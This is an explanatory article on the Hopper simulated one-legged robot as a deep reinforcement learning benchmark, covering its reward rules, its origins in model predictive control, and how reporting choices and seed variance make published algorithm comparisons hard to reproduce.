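# The Hopper locomotion task as a benchmark in deep reinforcement learning, and its reproducibility problems

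## The Hopper task and how algorithms are scored on it

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which neural networks learn by trial and error, use it to compare algorithms. They train each one on the task and report how well the resulting robot hops. A physics engine called MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) computes the robot's movements. The rules and the score come from Gymnasium, which *Gymnasium* (2024) presents as a maintained interface to a wide range of such tasks. Gymnasium is the successor to OpenAI Gym, which OpenAI released in 2016.

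The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, estimates in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that hundreds, and possibly thousands, of academic papers use its MuJoCo tasks. This wide use made Hopper a natural test case when researchers began to check whether published comparisons between algorithms were reliable. Much of what they found depends on how the task scores the robot's movement.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

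The environment is the simulated task, including its physics and rules. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that controls the robot. At every time step, the policy receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the robot's current state, and outputs an action. The environment then computes the physical consequences and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset until a fall or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and papers report it as the score for Hopper.

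A learning algorithm typically starts from a policy with random network weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make actions that led to more reward more likely. One complete training from scratch is called a run. Each run is affected by randomness in the initial weights, the robot's starting position, which varies slightly, and the exploration noise, which makes the policy try actions it would not otherwise choose. A number called the random seed determines all these random values. Two runs of the same code on the same task can produce quite different policies because their seeds differ, and this spread in results is called seed variance.

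Researchers also choose hyperparameters before training begins, including the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the amount of data in each update, and the size of the network.

### The robot, the rules and the reward

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page specifies Hopper-v5, the current version. The robot has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can topple forward or backward but not sideways. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the three hinges connecting these parts.

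The policy takes 11 numbers as input. Five are the height and angle of the torso and the angles of the three joints. The other six are the rates of change of those five and the torso's horizontal velocity. The robot's horizontal position is left out by default, which encourages a policy that hops the same way wherever the robot is.

MuJoCo advances the physics in increments of 0.002 seconds, and each action lasts for four of them. A time step is therefore 0.008 seconds, so the policy chooses 125 actions per simulated second. Every episode starts with the robot upright and its torso 1.25 metres high, but the environment shifts each position and velocity by a random amount of up to 0.005.

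An episode can last at most 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds. Stopping at this time limit is called truncation. An episode terminates early if the robot counts as fallen, which means its torso has dropped to 0.7 metres or lower, or has tilted by at least 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. This tilt is small enough that a robot can count as fallen with its foot still planted on the ground. The environment also ends the episode if the absolute value of any other state variable reaches 100.

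The reward at each step is

r = 1 + v − 0.001 × ‖a‖²

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the three torque values. The constant 1 is the survival bonus, which the software calls healthy_reward and which, until version 5 corrected an error, the environment also paid on the step in which the robot fell. The last term discourages violent movements, but it is tiny. With all three torques at their limit it comes to 0.003 per step, or 3 points over a full episode.

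All of this describes Gym Hopper, the version in OpenAI Gym and Gymnasium. The DeepMind Control Suite, a separate collection of tasks, has a different version, DMC Hopper, with four motors and no early termination.

### What a given score means

An episode's return is roughly the number of steps the robot survives plus 125 times the distance it travels forward in metres. The robot earns one point for each step it survives, plus its forward speed, which is the distance covered in that step divided by 0.008 seconds. Each metre therefore adds 125 points, however long it takes. The formula leaves out the few points deducted for effort. The examples below apply it to some simple kinds of behaviour.

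| Behaviour | Steps survived | Distance | Return, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunges forward at 1.5 m/s and falls | 100 | 1.2 m | 250 |
| Stands still | 1,000 | 0 m | 1,000 |
| Hops at 2.8 m/s and falls | 300 | 6.7 m | 1,140 |
| Hops slowly, at 1 m/s | 1,000 | 8 m | 2,000 |
| Hops at 2.8 m/s throughout | 1,000 | 22.4 m | 3,800 |

The final row corresponds to the "reward threshold" of 3,800 that the Farama Foundation lists for the task. The scores for standing still and for the fast hopper that falls differ by only 140 points, although the first robot has learned nothing about hopping and the second hops very well for 2.4 seconds.

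Scores tend to bunch together, although a robot could in principle score anything between these values. A likely reason is that learning to hop usually means scoring lower at first. A policy that has learned to stand still collects 1,000 points. To improve, it has to move, which risks a fall. At 1 m/s it earns 2 points per step and must stay up for 500 steps just to match its standing score. Even at 2.8 m/s it needs 264 steps, or about 2.1 seconds. Early attempts at hopping rarely last that long, so an algorithm that makes small improvements can get stuck at standing still. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) reported a similar problem on an earlier hopper with a different scoring scale. The natural gradient, an older method, failed to produce gaits that moved forward there, and the paper pointed out that balanced standing alone was enough to reach a certain score.

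Algorithms can also get stuck on lunging. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017), which used a closely related version of the task, described the aim as a stable hop that avoids "local minimum gaits like diving forward". An algorithm may settle for a dive worth 250 points, when standing is worth 1,000, partly because most algorithms do not train on the return itself. They train on a discounted sum, which typically multiplies the reward by another 0.99 for every step further into the future, so that a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37 per cent of its full value. Under this sum, calculated from the starting position, the lunge in the table is worth more than standing still, at about 158 against 100. Lasting, fast hopping is worth far more than either, with or without discounting.

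Once a robot can hop, a fall greatly lowers its score. At 2.8 m/s it earns 3.8 points per step, so a robot that falls at step 300 loses 2,660 points. Suppose an algorithm is run five times, and four of the resulting robots score 3,800 while the fifth falls at step 300. The average is 3,268, which is 532 points lower than if none had fallen. If two of the five fall at step 300, the average is 2,736. A difference of 532 points between two sets of five runs can therefore come from one additional fall, even if the algorithms are equally good.

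### The sister tasks and the main algorithms

Papers seldom report results on Hopper alone. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with six torques, no survival bonus and no early termination, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page. Walker2d is in effect Hopper with a second leg. It has six torques and the same form of reward, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, but its torso can tilt by a full radian before the episode ends. Swimmer is a chain of three links that uses two torques to push itself through a fluid, and its episodes never end early, according to the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* page. Of these four robots, only Hopper and Walker2d can lose most of their score because of one misstep, and Hopper has a much narrower margin for error.

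Four algorithms recur in the comparisons. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the size of each policy update using the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits updates with a simpler method. It clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action to a narrow interval around 1, so that larger changes bring no further gain in the objective. Both algorithms are on-policy, so they need fresh data from the current policy for each round of updates.

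Deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, is off-policy, meaning that it stores and reuses past experience. It uses this experience to estimate the return from each action, and it trains a policy without built-in randomness to choose the actions with the highest estimates. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) described DDPG as data-efficient but extremely brittle, and proposed their own algorithm, SAC, as a remedy. SAC also reuses past experience, but it trains a policy with built-in randomness and rewards it for both high return and varied actions.

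### From training runs to a published number

In a typical evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds and ran one evaluation episode every 1,000 training steps. To measure what the policy had learned without the effect of exploration, they turned off the exploration noise for DDPG and PPO during these episodes, and for SAC they used the mean action instead of a random sample. They then plotted the evaluation returns against the number of training steps as a learning curve, which showed the mean of the five runs with a shaded band from the worst run to the best.

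Shaded bands do not always have that meaning. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, an improved relative of DDPG, trained each algorithm ten times for a million steps, or a little over two hours of simulated hopping. Its bands showed half a standard deviation, and its curves were smoothed averages. For the five imaginary runs above, four at 3,800 and one at 1,140, a band from worst to best would run from 1,140 to 3,800. A band of half a standard deviation on either side of the mean would run from about 2,670 to 3,860, which leaves out the lowest score and extends above the highest. A reader comparing the two figures by eye would think they showed two algorithms of very different reliability, though the data are the same.

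Researchers must also choose how to condense a learning curve into one number. The final return is the score at the end of training, taken from the last evaluation or the last few. The average return is the mean over all evaluations during training, so it favours algorithms that learn quickly. The maximum return is the best result at any point. If a run climbs to 3,500 halfway through and then deteriorates until the robot merely stands, its final return is 1,000 and its maximum is 3,500. The maximum hides any such collapse, and it also benefits from luck because it is the highest of what may be hundreds of noisy measurements.

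The TD3 paper scored algorithms by their "max average return", which on Hopper was 3,564 for TD3, 2,997 for SAC, 2,471 for TRPO, 2,165 for PPO and 2,020 for DDPG. PPO's score could come from ten robots that all hop steadily at about 1.2 m/s. It could also come from a mixture, since four robots that score 3,800 and six that fall at step 300 average 2,204. In a set of ten runs, replacing one of the higher-scoring robots with one that falls lowers the mean by 266 points, nearly as much as the 307-point gap between TRPO and PPO.

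The plus-or-minus sign after a score can mean different things. TD3's ± 115 is one standard deviation over ten runs. *PPO Agent playing Hopper-v3*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports 2,410 ± 10 for a single trained agent, so its ± cannot be a spread between training runs and is presumably the variation between episodes. That variation is often small, because the starting positions are nearly identical and a stable robot hops much the same way each time. It doesn't show how much the score would change if someone trained the agent again with another seed.

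Even within one run, an algorithm's score depends on when training stops. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took policies from various stages of training with TD3, SAC and PPO. For each policy, they computed 1,000 alternative updates from different batches of data and measured the return after applying each update on its own, mostly in Brax, a different physics simulator with its own version of Hopper. Some policies barely changed, but for others, up to roughly a tenth of the updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. Two Hopper policies trained with SAC had similar returns, but one hopped upright and stayed steady after the updates, while the other had a curved, sometimes faster gait and could fall after a single update. The robots that failed collected reward at almost the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep.

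Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured the same effect for PPO on Brax's Hopper and found a standard deviation of 234 points between policies one update apart, averaged over ten seeds. They reduced it to 58 with a version of PPO that adds a penalty when its predicted returns include too many extreme values. This variation comes from the learning process, so running more evaluation episodes with the final policy will not reveal it.

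Rahn and colleagues also mixed the network weights of pairs of policies in varying proportions. When both policies came from the same run, the mixtures generally kept hopping, even if the two were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. When the policies came from different runs, the return collapsed over whole ranges of proportions. The researchers conjecture that each run specialises early in one family of behaviours and stays with it. If they are right, evaluating one trained policy a hundred times tests only one way of hopping, and only new runs can show what else the algorithm might have produced.

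## The first simulated hoppers, 2011 to 2015

Hopper began as a problem in control engineering, where the designer usually knows a robot's equations of motion and uses them to work out how it should move. *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2011) used a simulated one-legged robot to demonstrate a new planning method that involved no trial-and-error learning. By the end of 2015, two other papers had described training neural networks to control similar robots without giving the algorithms the equations.

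### The planar hopper of 2011

The robot's foot, lower leg and upper leg were each 50 centimetres long, and two motorised joints connected them. Five numbers describe such a robot's pose in a vertical plane (two for its position, one for its tilt and two for its joints). Together with their rates of change, they make a ten-dimensional state.

The researchers defined the task by a cost, which the controller had to keep as low as possible. At each step it was

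cost = 10(v − 1)² + 0.1(h − 1)² + 0.01‖u‖²

where v is the forward speed of the robot's centre of mass in metres per second, h is the height of the centre of mass in metres, and u contains the two motor commands. Speed matters far more than height. Moving 0.1 m/s too fast or too slowly costs as much as being a whole metre too high or too low. Standing still costs 10 points per step for the speed error, and so does travelling at 2 m/s. Gym Hopper has no such target speed: it pays the robot for standing and pays it more the faster it goes.

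### Why replanning alone failed

The starting point was model predictive control. At every time step, the computer uses the equations of motion to predict where different sequences of motor commands would lead. It looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost over a short period, sends only the first command to the robot, and then plans again from the resulting state. To save time, each search starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step.

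This failed completely on the hopper, and Erez and colleagues explained why. Landing raises the cost immediately because it slows the robot down, while the benefit of pushing off again comes later. If the planning period is too short to include that benefit, the lowest-cost plan is to pull up the leg and stay in the air a little longer. At first this does no harm, because the robot carries out only the first command of each plan. But avoiding the ground takes increasingly strange contortions, until a landing becomes inevitable. The computer then has to plan the landing starting from a contorted movement, and it runs out of time.

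To address this, they added an estimate of all the costs that would come after the end of the plan. This took two stages of preparation, and they ran each stage only once.

They began by searching for the best repeating hop, which they represented as 40 states spaced 20 milliseconds apart, with the last leading back to the first, so a full cycle lasted 0.8 seconds. The search adjusted the states directly. For each pair of neighbouring states, it calculated the motor commands that came closest to producing the transition and penalised any remaining violation of the equations of motion. It could therefore pass through physically impossible movements on the way to a possible one, which can keep a search from getting stuck. The search took about an hour on an ordinary dual-core processor.

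They then estimated how good or bad it was to be in any state near this cycle. The total cost of hopping forever is infinite, so they measured each state by how far its future costs would depart from the average:

V(x) = sum over all future steps of (cost at that step − c)

where c is the average cost per step around the cycle. Near each of the 40 states, they approximated V with a quadratic function of the ten state variables. The usual way to compute such a function is to work backwards from the end of a movement, but a cycle has no end, and for the hopper this approach did not produce robust behaviour. The researchers instead fitted all 40 functions together, so that each agreed as closely as possible with its neighbour. That took about five minutes.

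Using V, the computer could again plan in real time. It planned only ten steps ahead, minimising the cost of those steps plus V at the final state. Pulling up the leg no longer appeared to be a low-cost move, because V included the costs it would cause later. When nothing disturbed the robot, one round of optimisation per time step was enough, and the controller ran in real time on a standard laptop.

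### Getting up after a fall

The 2011 hopper could recover after being thrown to the ground. In the paper's example, it started upside down in mid-air, hit the ground, got back onto its foot and resumed hopping. Nobody had computed this recovery in advance, and the planner only had to find a route back to states near the hopping cycle, where V was accurate.

Gym Hopper ends the episode when the hopper falls, so a policy trained on it never practises standing up. In this respect, the benchmark is less demanding than the work that inspired it.

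Erez and colleagues also lengthened the robot's top segment from 50 to 80 centimetres while the planner kept using the old measurements, and the robot still hopped. They concluded that it could recover from any perturbation. Their evidence was a video and a series of still frames, with no count of attempts and failures. This showed that the method could work, but it gave later researchers no score to compare other methods against.

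The Farama Foundation's documentation for Gymnasium credits this work as the basis of Hopper but gives its title as "Infinite Horizon Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Periodic Tasks". The published title ends in "for Periodic Tasks with Contacts". The error may come from an early draft, since a 2012 paper by the same three researchers lists a manuscript under review with the title that Gymnasium uses. A research page at the University of Washington, where Todorov worked, gives a third version, ending in "nonlinear periodic tasks with contacts".

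### What MuJoCo added

The 2011 paper does not mention MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Gym Hopper. It computes the forces between the foot and the ground with a stochastic version of a linear complementarity problem, a set of conditions under which the ground can push the foot only where they touch and can never pull it. MuJoCo already existed, however. Todorov introduced it by name in *Trajectory optimization*, a set of slides from about the same time, and then presented the hopping robot as an application of real-time planning.

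Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) described MuJoCo as a physics engine tailored to model-based control. It represents a robot by its joint angles, so the segments cannot drift apart. Users can describe a new robot in a text file. MuJoCo's main attractions for planning were its speed and its treatment of contact.

In a 2012 companion paper, *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*, Tassa, Erez and Todorov explained why simulation speed mattered so much. A planner simulates small changes to each state variable to measure their effect on the next state. For a robot with 40 state variables and a plan of 50 steps, each lasting 10 milliseconds, nudging every variable up and down at every step takes 40 × 2 × 50 = 4,000 simulated steps, or 40 seconds of simulated time. If the planner has only about 10 milliseconds to do this, the engine must run 4,000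 times faster than real time, which no engine then available was built to do.

Contact is difficult because forces change abruptly when a foot touches a hard surface. While the foot is a centimetre above the ground, moving it slightly lower produces no contact force, so a planner that improves its plan through small adjustments cannot detect that the ground would be useful. One alternative is to model the surfaces as very stiff springs, but this requires time steps of around a microsecond.

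Tassa and colleagues used a cheaper approximation that worked with steps of 1 to 10 milliseconds. It replaces the sharp rule "no force without contact", which mathematically is max(x, 0), with the smooth curve

(√(x² + β²) + x) / 2

where a larger β gives a softer transition. At x = 0 this curve has the value β/2 instead of zero, so a small force begins to act just before the foot lands. The physics becomes slightly less realistic, but the planner can now tell which way to move the foot.

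With these tools, Tassa and colleagues reported that they could solve one-legged hopping in real time without precomputing anything. They also used no estimate of later costs, although replanning without one had failed completely a year earlier. They credit combined improvements to the simulator, the contact model, the optimisation method and the cost functions. They do not establish which of these made the hopper succeed, because their detailed results are for a much harder task, a humanoid getting up from the floor, which still ran seven times slower than real time. The evidence for the hopper is again a video.

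### From planning to learning

By 2012, control engineers could make a simulated robot hop in real time, but they relied on a planner that could run the equations of motion thousands of times before each movement. Reinforcement learning researchers study whether an algorithm can find a gait just by trying actions and observing the resulting states and rewards.

In 2013, guided policy search combined the two approaches. It used a planner to generate examples of good movements, then trained neural networks on them to control swimming, hopping and walking robots that moved in two dimensions. The examples helped because direct trial and error with hundreds of network parameters often got stuck on poor solutions. The planner still needed a model of the robot. In *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, Levine and Abbeel removed the need to know that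 model's equations in advance. They fitted simple linear models to data from the robot's own attempts and planned with those. Each model was valid only around a particular part of a movement.

The algorithms that made Hopper familiar to machine learning researchers did no planning. They did not use the derivatives that MuJoCo was designed to compute quickly, but they needed enormous amounts of simulated experience. By 2014, MuJoCo could simulate a humanoid with 27 degrees of freedom 100 times faster than real time on a single processor core, as Todorov reported in *Convex and analytically-invertible dynamics with contacts and constraints*. The engine is now free and open source, and its website still describes model-based optimisation as its original purpose.

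### The TRPO experiments

*Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the 2015 paper that introduced TRPO, used a MuJoCo hopper with three motors and a 12-dimensional state. Adding one joint to the 2011 design accounts for the two extra dimensions, an angle and its rate of change. Gym Hopper's 11 observations fit the same design with the horizontal position left out. The reward at each step was

r = v − 0.00001 × ‖u‖² + 1

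where v is forward speed, u contains the joint torques, and the robot received the final 1 as long as it had not fallen. An episode ended when the torso's height or angle crossed a threshold. Gym Hopper has the same combination of a speed reward, an effort penalty, a survival bonus and early termination.

The policy was a small neural network with 4,806 adjustable parameters. It produced an average torque for each motor, and the torque applied was a random draw around that average. These draws provided the exploration noise, and training also adjusted how widely they varied.

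Each round of training simulated a million steps and estimated Q(s, a), the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. The algorithm then looked for a new policy that maximised

average of [π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] × Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability density that a policy assigns to action a in state s. The average increases when actions with high values become more likely. But the data come from the old policy, so the estimate becomes unreliable if the new policy behaves very differently. TRPO therefore requires the average KL divergence between the two policies to stay at or below 0.01.

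This limit is a practical substitute for a theoretical guarantee. The paper proves that a new policy's return is at least as high as an estimate from the old data minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where

C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest amount by which any single action is better or worse than the policy's average behaviour. With the hopper's discount factor of 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε. A penalty this heavy allows only tiny updates. The practical algorithm replaces it with a fixed limit on the average divergence rather than the maximum, which permits larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee of improvement.

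The researchers tested two ways of collecting data. In the "single path" version, the robot made 1,000 attempts per round, each up to 1,000 steps long. The "vine" version returned the simulator to selected states and tried four different actions from each, which allowed the actions to be compared more precisely. This version is largely confined to simulation because a physical robot cannot be returned so exactly to the middle of a hop.

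They compared both versions with several alternatives:

- The cross-entropy method and covariance matrix adaptation try out many sets of network parameters and favour those with high returns, without calculating gradients.
- The natural gradient method resembles single-path TRPO but uses a fixed penalty on policy changes instead of a fixed limit.
- A variant of TRPO estimated the effect of parameter changes on the policy in a different way, to check whether that detail mattered.

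The researchers ran each algorithm five times and plotted the average learning curve. Both versions of TRPO learned to hop forward. The two gradient-free methods did poorly, which the paper attributed to the large number of parameters, and the natural gradient method learned only to balance. The comparison between TRPO and the natural gradient is the most informative, because the two algorithms are so similar and the researchers tuned the natural gradient's step size. They tried a range of values, each three times the last, and kept the one with the best final performance. The TRPO variant improved at about the same rate as the original, so the fixed limit appears to have made the difference.

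The paper gives no table of final scores for the hopper, so other researchers had no exact number to match. Its hopper plots also use an unusual scale, probably cost (the negative of reward) averaged over steps. The caption gives −1 as the score for standing still, although the robot earns a bonus of +1 per step, and the paper's plots for Atari video games also show cost. On Atari, the researchers ran each version of TRPO only once per game. They warned that performance varied substantially from run to run and said they had lacked the time to measure the variation.

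TRPO trained for 200 rounds of a million simulated steps each, or 200 million steps in total. At Gym Hopper's 0.008 seconds per step, that would be more than 18 days of continuous hopping. But the algorithm didn't need the equations of motion or a description of what a hop looks like.

### The hopper in the DDPG paper

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG and tested it on more than 20 simulated tasks with the same hyperparameters. Erez and Tassa co-wrote the paper. The DDPG hopper had four motors and a 14-dimensional state, and the paper describes the task as keeping a one-legged robot from falling. This differs from TRPO's hopper task, which rewarded forward speed.

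The researchers reported scores on a relative scale:

score = (return − random return) / (planner return − random return)

A policy that acts at random therefore scores 0, and one that matches the planner scores 1. The planner, a version of the one that had solved hopping in 2012, had full access to the equations of motion, while the algorithms measured against it had to learn to hop.

Each version of DDPG had five runs of at most 2.5 million steps. One version received the robot's state as numbers, and another received only rendered images. A third received the numbers but lacked target networks, which are slowly changing copies of the networks being trained. DDPG learns to predict returns partly from its own earlier predictions, so errors can compound. Target networks help by keeping those earlier predictions steady.

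| Version | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG with state variables | 0.676 | 0.936 |
| DDPG with images | 0.112 | 0.924 |
| No target networks | 0.078 | 0.917 |

The three versions have almost equal best scores, all close to the planner's. The average score of DDPG with state variables was six times that of DDPG with images and almost nine times that of the version without target networks. If the five runs in each average include the best one, the other four runs with images averaged about −0.09, slightly worse than acting at random. Reporting only the best scores would have hidden nearly all of the benefit of target networks.

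Lillicrap and colleagues remarked that TRPO appeared to be much less data-efficient than their own method, DDPG. The hopper experiments seem to support this, since DDPG used at most 2.5 million steps and TRPO used 200 million, but the robots had different numbers of motors and different goals. The papers also reported their results on different scales, so readers could not tell which algorithm was better at making a robot hop.

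## rllab and OpenAI Gym make the task a shared standard

In April 2016, a group mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, released rllab, and OpenAI released OpenAI Gym. Both were open-source collections of tasks on which any researcher could test an algorithm, and both included Hopper. John Schulman, the first author of the TRPO paper, worked on both.

### The 31 tasks of rllab

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, argued that nobody could measure progress in continuous control without a commonly adopted benchmark. In continuous control, an action such as a torque can take any value within a range. Researchers working on discrete actions, like the button presses of a video game, already shared a collection of Atari games. rllab offered 31 tasks of four kinds:

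- Five basic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.
- Seven locomotion tasks: Swimmer, Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a simple and a full humanoid.
- Fifteen partially observable tasks, which made each basic task harder in three ways: by hiding the velocities, by adding sensor noise and delays, or by changing the physical properties between episodes.
- Four hierarchical tasks, in which Swimmer or Ant had to collect food or find its way through a maze.

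rllab's Hopper had the same four body parts and three motors as Gym Hopper, and it also rewarded speed and survival. But its policy received 20 numbers instead of 11, and the coefficient of the effort penalty was 0.005 instead of 0.001. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so standing still earned about 500 points, half as much as in Gym. The published rules also contain a slip. They end the episode when the robot's tilt is *below* 0.2 radians, which would stop every upright robot at once. The source code presumably had the condition the right way round.

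### Tuning and scores

Duan and colleagues compared eight algorithms, with a standard budget of 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 25 million steps per run. These are their Hopper scores, with the mean and standard deviation over five runs:

| Algorithm | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Limits the KL divergence of each update | 1,183 ± 150 |
| TNPG | Natural gradient with steps scaled to a chosen KL divergence | 1,155 ± 58 |
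| REINFORCE | Makes actions that led to high returns more likely | 714 ± 29 |
| RWR | Refits the policy to its own past actions, weighted by return | 553 ± 71 |
| DDPG | Learns action values from stored experience | 267 ± 44 |
| REPS | Limits how much information each update discards | 87 ± 18 |
| CEM | Tries random changes to the network and keeps the best | 63 ± 8 |
| CMA-ES | Also learns which changes work well together | 20 ± 14 |

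A random policy scored 8. TRPO and TNPG were effectively tied, since the 28-point gap between them is small compared with TRPO's spread. Unlike the natural gradient method that failed in 2015, TNPG controls the size of each policy change. Its success suggests that this control matters more than TRPO's other refinements.

The choice of task could reverse the ranking of DDPG and TRPO. On Hopper, DDPG scored less than a quarter as much as TRPO. On Half-Cheetah, it had the highest mean of any algorithm, 2,149 against TRPO's 1,914, although its runs varied too much to make that lead certain.

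The researchers did not tune all the algorithms in the same way. For most, they searched for good hyperparameters on two tasks of each kind, running every setting with five seeds. They chose the setting with the highest mean return minus its standard deviation, which penalises erratic learning. The two locomotion tasks were Swimmer and Ant. For Hopper, the researchers tried the best settings from each and reported whichever scored higher. They did no such search for DDPG, instead using the hyperparameters that Lillicrap and colleagues had published for their own tasks, with all rewards multiplied by 0.1.

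Anyone trying to reproduce the tuning will also find contradictory step sizes for Swimmer. The main text gives the best values as 0.05 for TNPG and 0.1 for TRPO, and attributes TRPO's slightly faster learning to its larger steps. The supplementary tables list 0.1 for TNPG and 0.05 for TRPO.

The scores are averages over every episode of training, so they are a poor measure of how well the final robots hopped. On Hopper, this average gives extra weight to the early phase, because each round has a fixed 50,000 steps. If the robot falls after 50 steps, a round contains 1,000 episodes. If it always survives for 500 steps, a round contains only 100. Suppose the robot falls at step 50 in every episode of the first 50 rounds, earning 75 points per episode, then hops to the end in the remaining 450 rounds, earning 1,500 points per episode. The run's score is 750, half of what the trained robot achieves.

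### The interface and version numbers of OpenAI Gym

When OpenAI announced Gym, it said two problems were slowing research. Existing collections of tasks had too little variety and were often hard to set up, and papers used slightly different versions of the same task. For example, the hoppers in the TRPO and DDPG papers had different motors and goals.

In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) described an interface built around two commands. The "reset" command starts an episode and returns the first observation. The "step" command takes an action, advances the simulation and returns the next observation, the reward, a flag showing whether the episode is over, and additional information. A training program calls "step" until the flag is true and then calls "reset" again. The flag is true whether Hopper fell or reached the time limit.

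Gym standardised only the environment and left researchers free to organise their algorithms. A program could learn after every step or collect a large batch of experience first. Because every task responded to the same commands, a researcher whose code worked on a pendulum could try it on Hopper with little extra work.

Each Gym environment also had a version number, as in OpenAI's example, Hopper-v0. OpenAI would raise the number whenever it changed a task, so that results under one name would stay comparable. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, suspected that this may have worked against standardisation, since several versions were soon in use and many papers did not specify which one they had run. The numbers at least allowed researchers to report the version, but Gym's scores were still not comparable with rllab's, where even the length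 of an episode was different.

By the time Gym passed to the Farama Foundation, it had become, according to *Gymnasium*, the de facto standard interface for deep reinforcement learning.

### A scoreboard that was not meant as a contest

Gym came with a website where users could upload their results. The software recorded each step and reset, which was enough to draw a learning curve, and it could also save videos. Brockman and colleagues wanted to measure both final performance and how quickly an algorithm learned, for instance by counting the episodes it needed to reach a threshold. They warned that comparing final performance alone could amount to comparing computing resources, because more computation can always improve performance.

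Brockman and colleagues took some inspiration from Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests, but wanted their scoreboards to encourage people to share code and ideas. Most machine learning contests have a hidden test set, but researchers train and evaluate Hopper on the same task, so they can adjust an algorithm until it suits Hopper without making it better at anything else. To guard against this, Brockman and colleagues asked users to submit a description of their method, its parameters and a link to the code, so that others could judge whether the algorithm was overfitted. OpenAI also said that the generality of a technique mattered more than its score, and kept a curated list of interesting contributions instead of a traditional leaderboard.

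### The same tasks in paper after paper

OpenAI's researchers used seven Gym tasks to choose between versions of PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They tested 11 settings, with three runs per task and a million steps per run. The 231 runs took 231 million steps in total, slightly more than the 200 million in a single TRPO run on the 2015 hopper. The researchers rescaled the scores on each task so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged them. Clipping the probability ratio to within 0.2 of 1 scored highest, at 0.82. Removing the clipping gave −0.39, largely because of a very low score on HalfCheetah.

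They then used the best-scoring setting to compare PPO with other algorithms on the same seven tasks. Gym's designers, including Schulman, the PPO paper's first author, had worried about this kind of parameter tuning. The other algorithms were also tuned, and the researchers tested PPO on 49 Atari games as well, so its success did not depend on these seven tasks alone. But the choice of settings may partly explain the size of its lead on Hopper.

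OpenAI also helped to standardise the algorithms that new work had to beat. In May 2017 it began releasing Baselines, a collection of reference implementations. OpenAI (2017) explained that reinforcement learning results were noisy and that the algorithms left room for subtle bugs. Its staff had examined ten popular reimplementations and found bugs in six, which the creators later confirmed. OpenAI hoped that reliable code would prevent apparent advances that came only from comparing a new method with a broken or badly tuned old one. The first release covered an algorithm for Atari games, and OpenAI later added PPO and TRPO.

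The TD3 paper used the PPO and TRPO implementations from Baselines. Sharing code saved work and made papers easier to compare, but any weakness in that code would affect the scores in every paper that used it.

By 2018 the choice of tasks had largely settled:

| Paper | Tasks besides Hopper | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (2017) | HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Reacher, InvertedPendulum, InvertedDoublePendulum | 3 |
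| TD3 (2018) | HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant, Reacher, InvertedPendulum, InvertedDoublePendulum | 10 |
| SAC (2018) | HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid, rllab's Humanoid | 5 |

Reacher is a robot arm that has to touch a target, and the two pendulum tasks involve balancing poles on a cart. The PPO and TD3 papers use the same tasks, except that the TD3 paper has Ant in place of Swimmer. The SAC paper drops the simplest tasks and adds humanoids. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that SAC had a large advantage on the humanoids and performed about as well as existing methods on the easier tasks.

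Also in 2018, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, described Hopper, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Ant, Humanoid and a snake robot as "standard continuous control benchmark tasks". Two of rllab's creators, Duan and Abbeel, were co-authors. Only Hopper and HalfCheetah appear in all four papers.

### Why researchers chose Hopper

One documented reason for using Hopper is that it needs little computation. The PPO researchers wrote that they wanted a "computationally cheap benchmark" because they had so many settings to test. *Proximal Policy Optimization via Enhanced Exploration Efficiency* (2020) cites the available computers and the training time as reasons for using Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Swimmer. It is safe to infer that Hopper needs little computation because its list of observations is short. A policy for Hopper takes 11 numbers as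 input, while one for Atari typically takes images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers each. The PPO policy for Hopper had only about 5,100 adjustable parameters.

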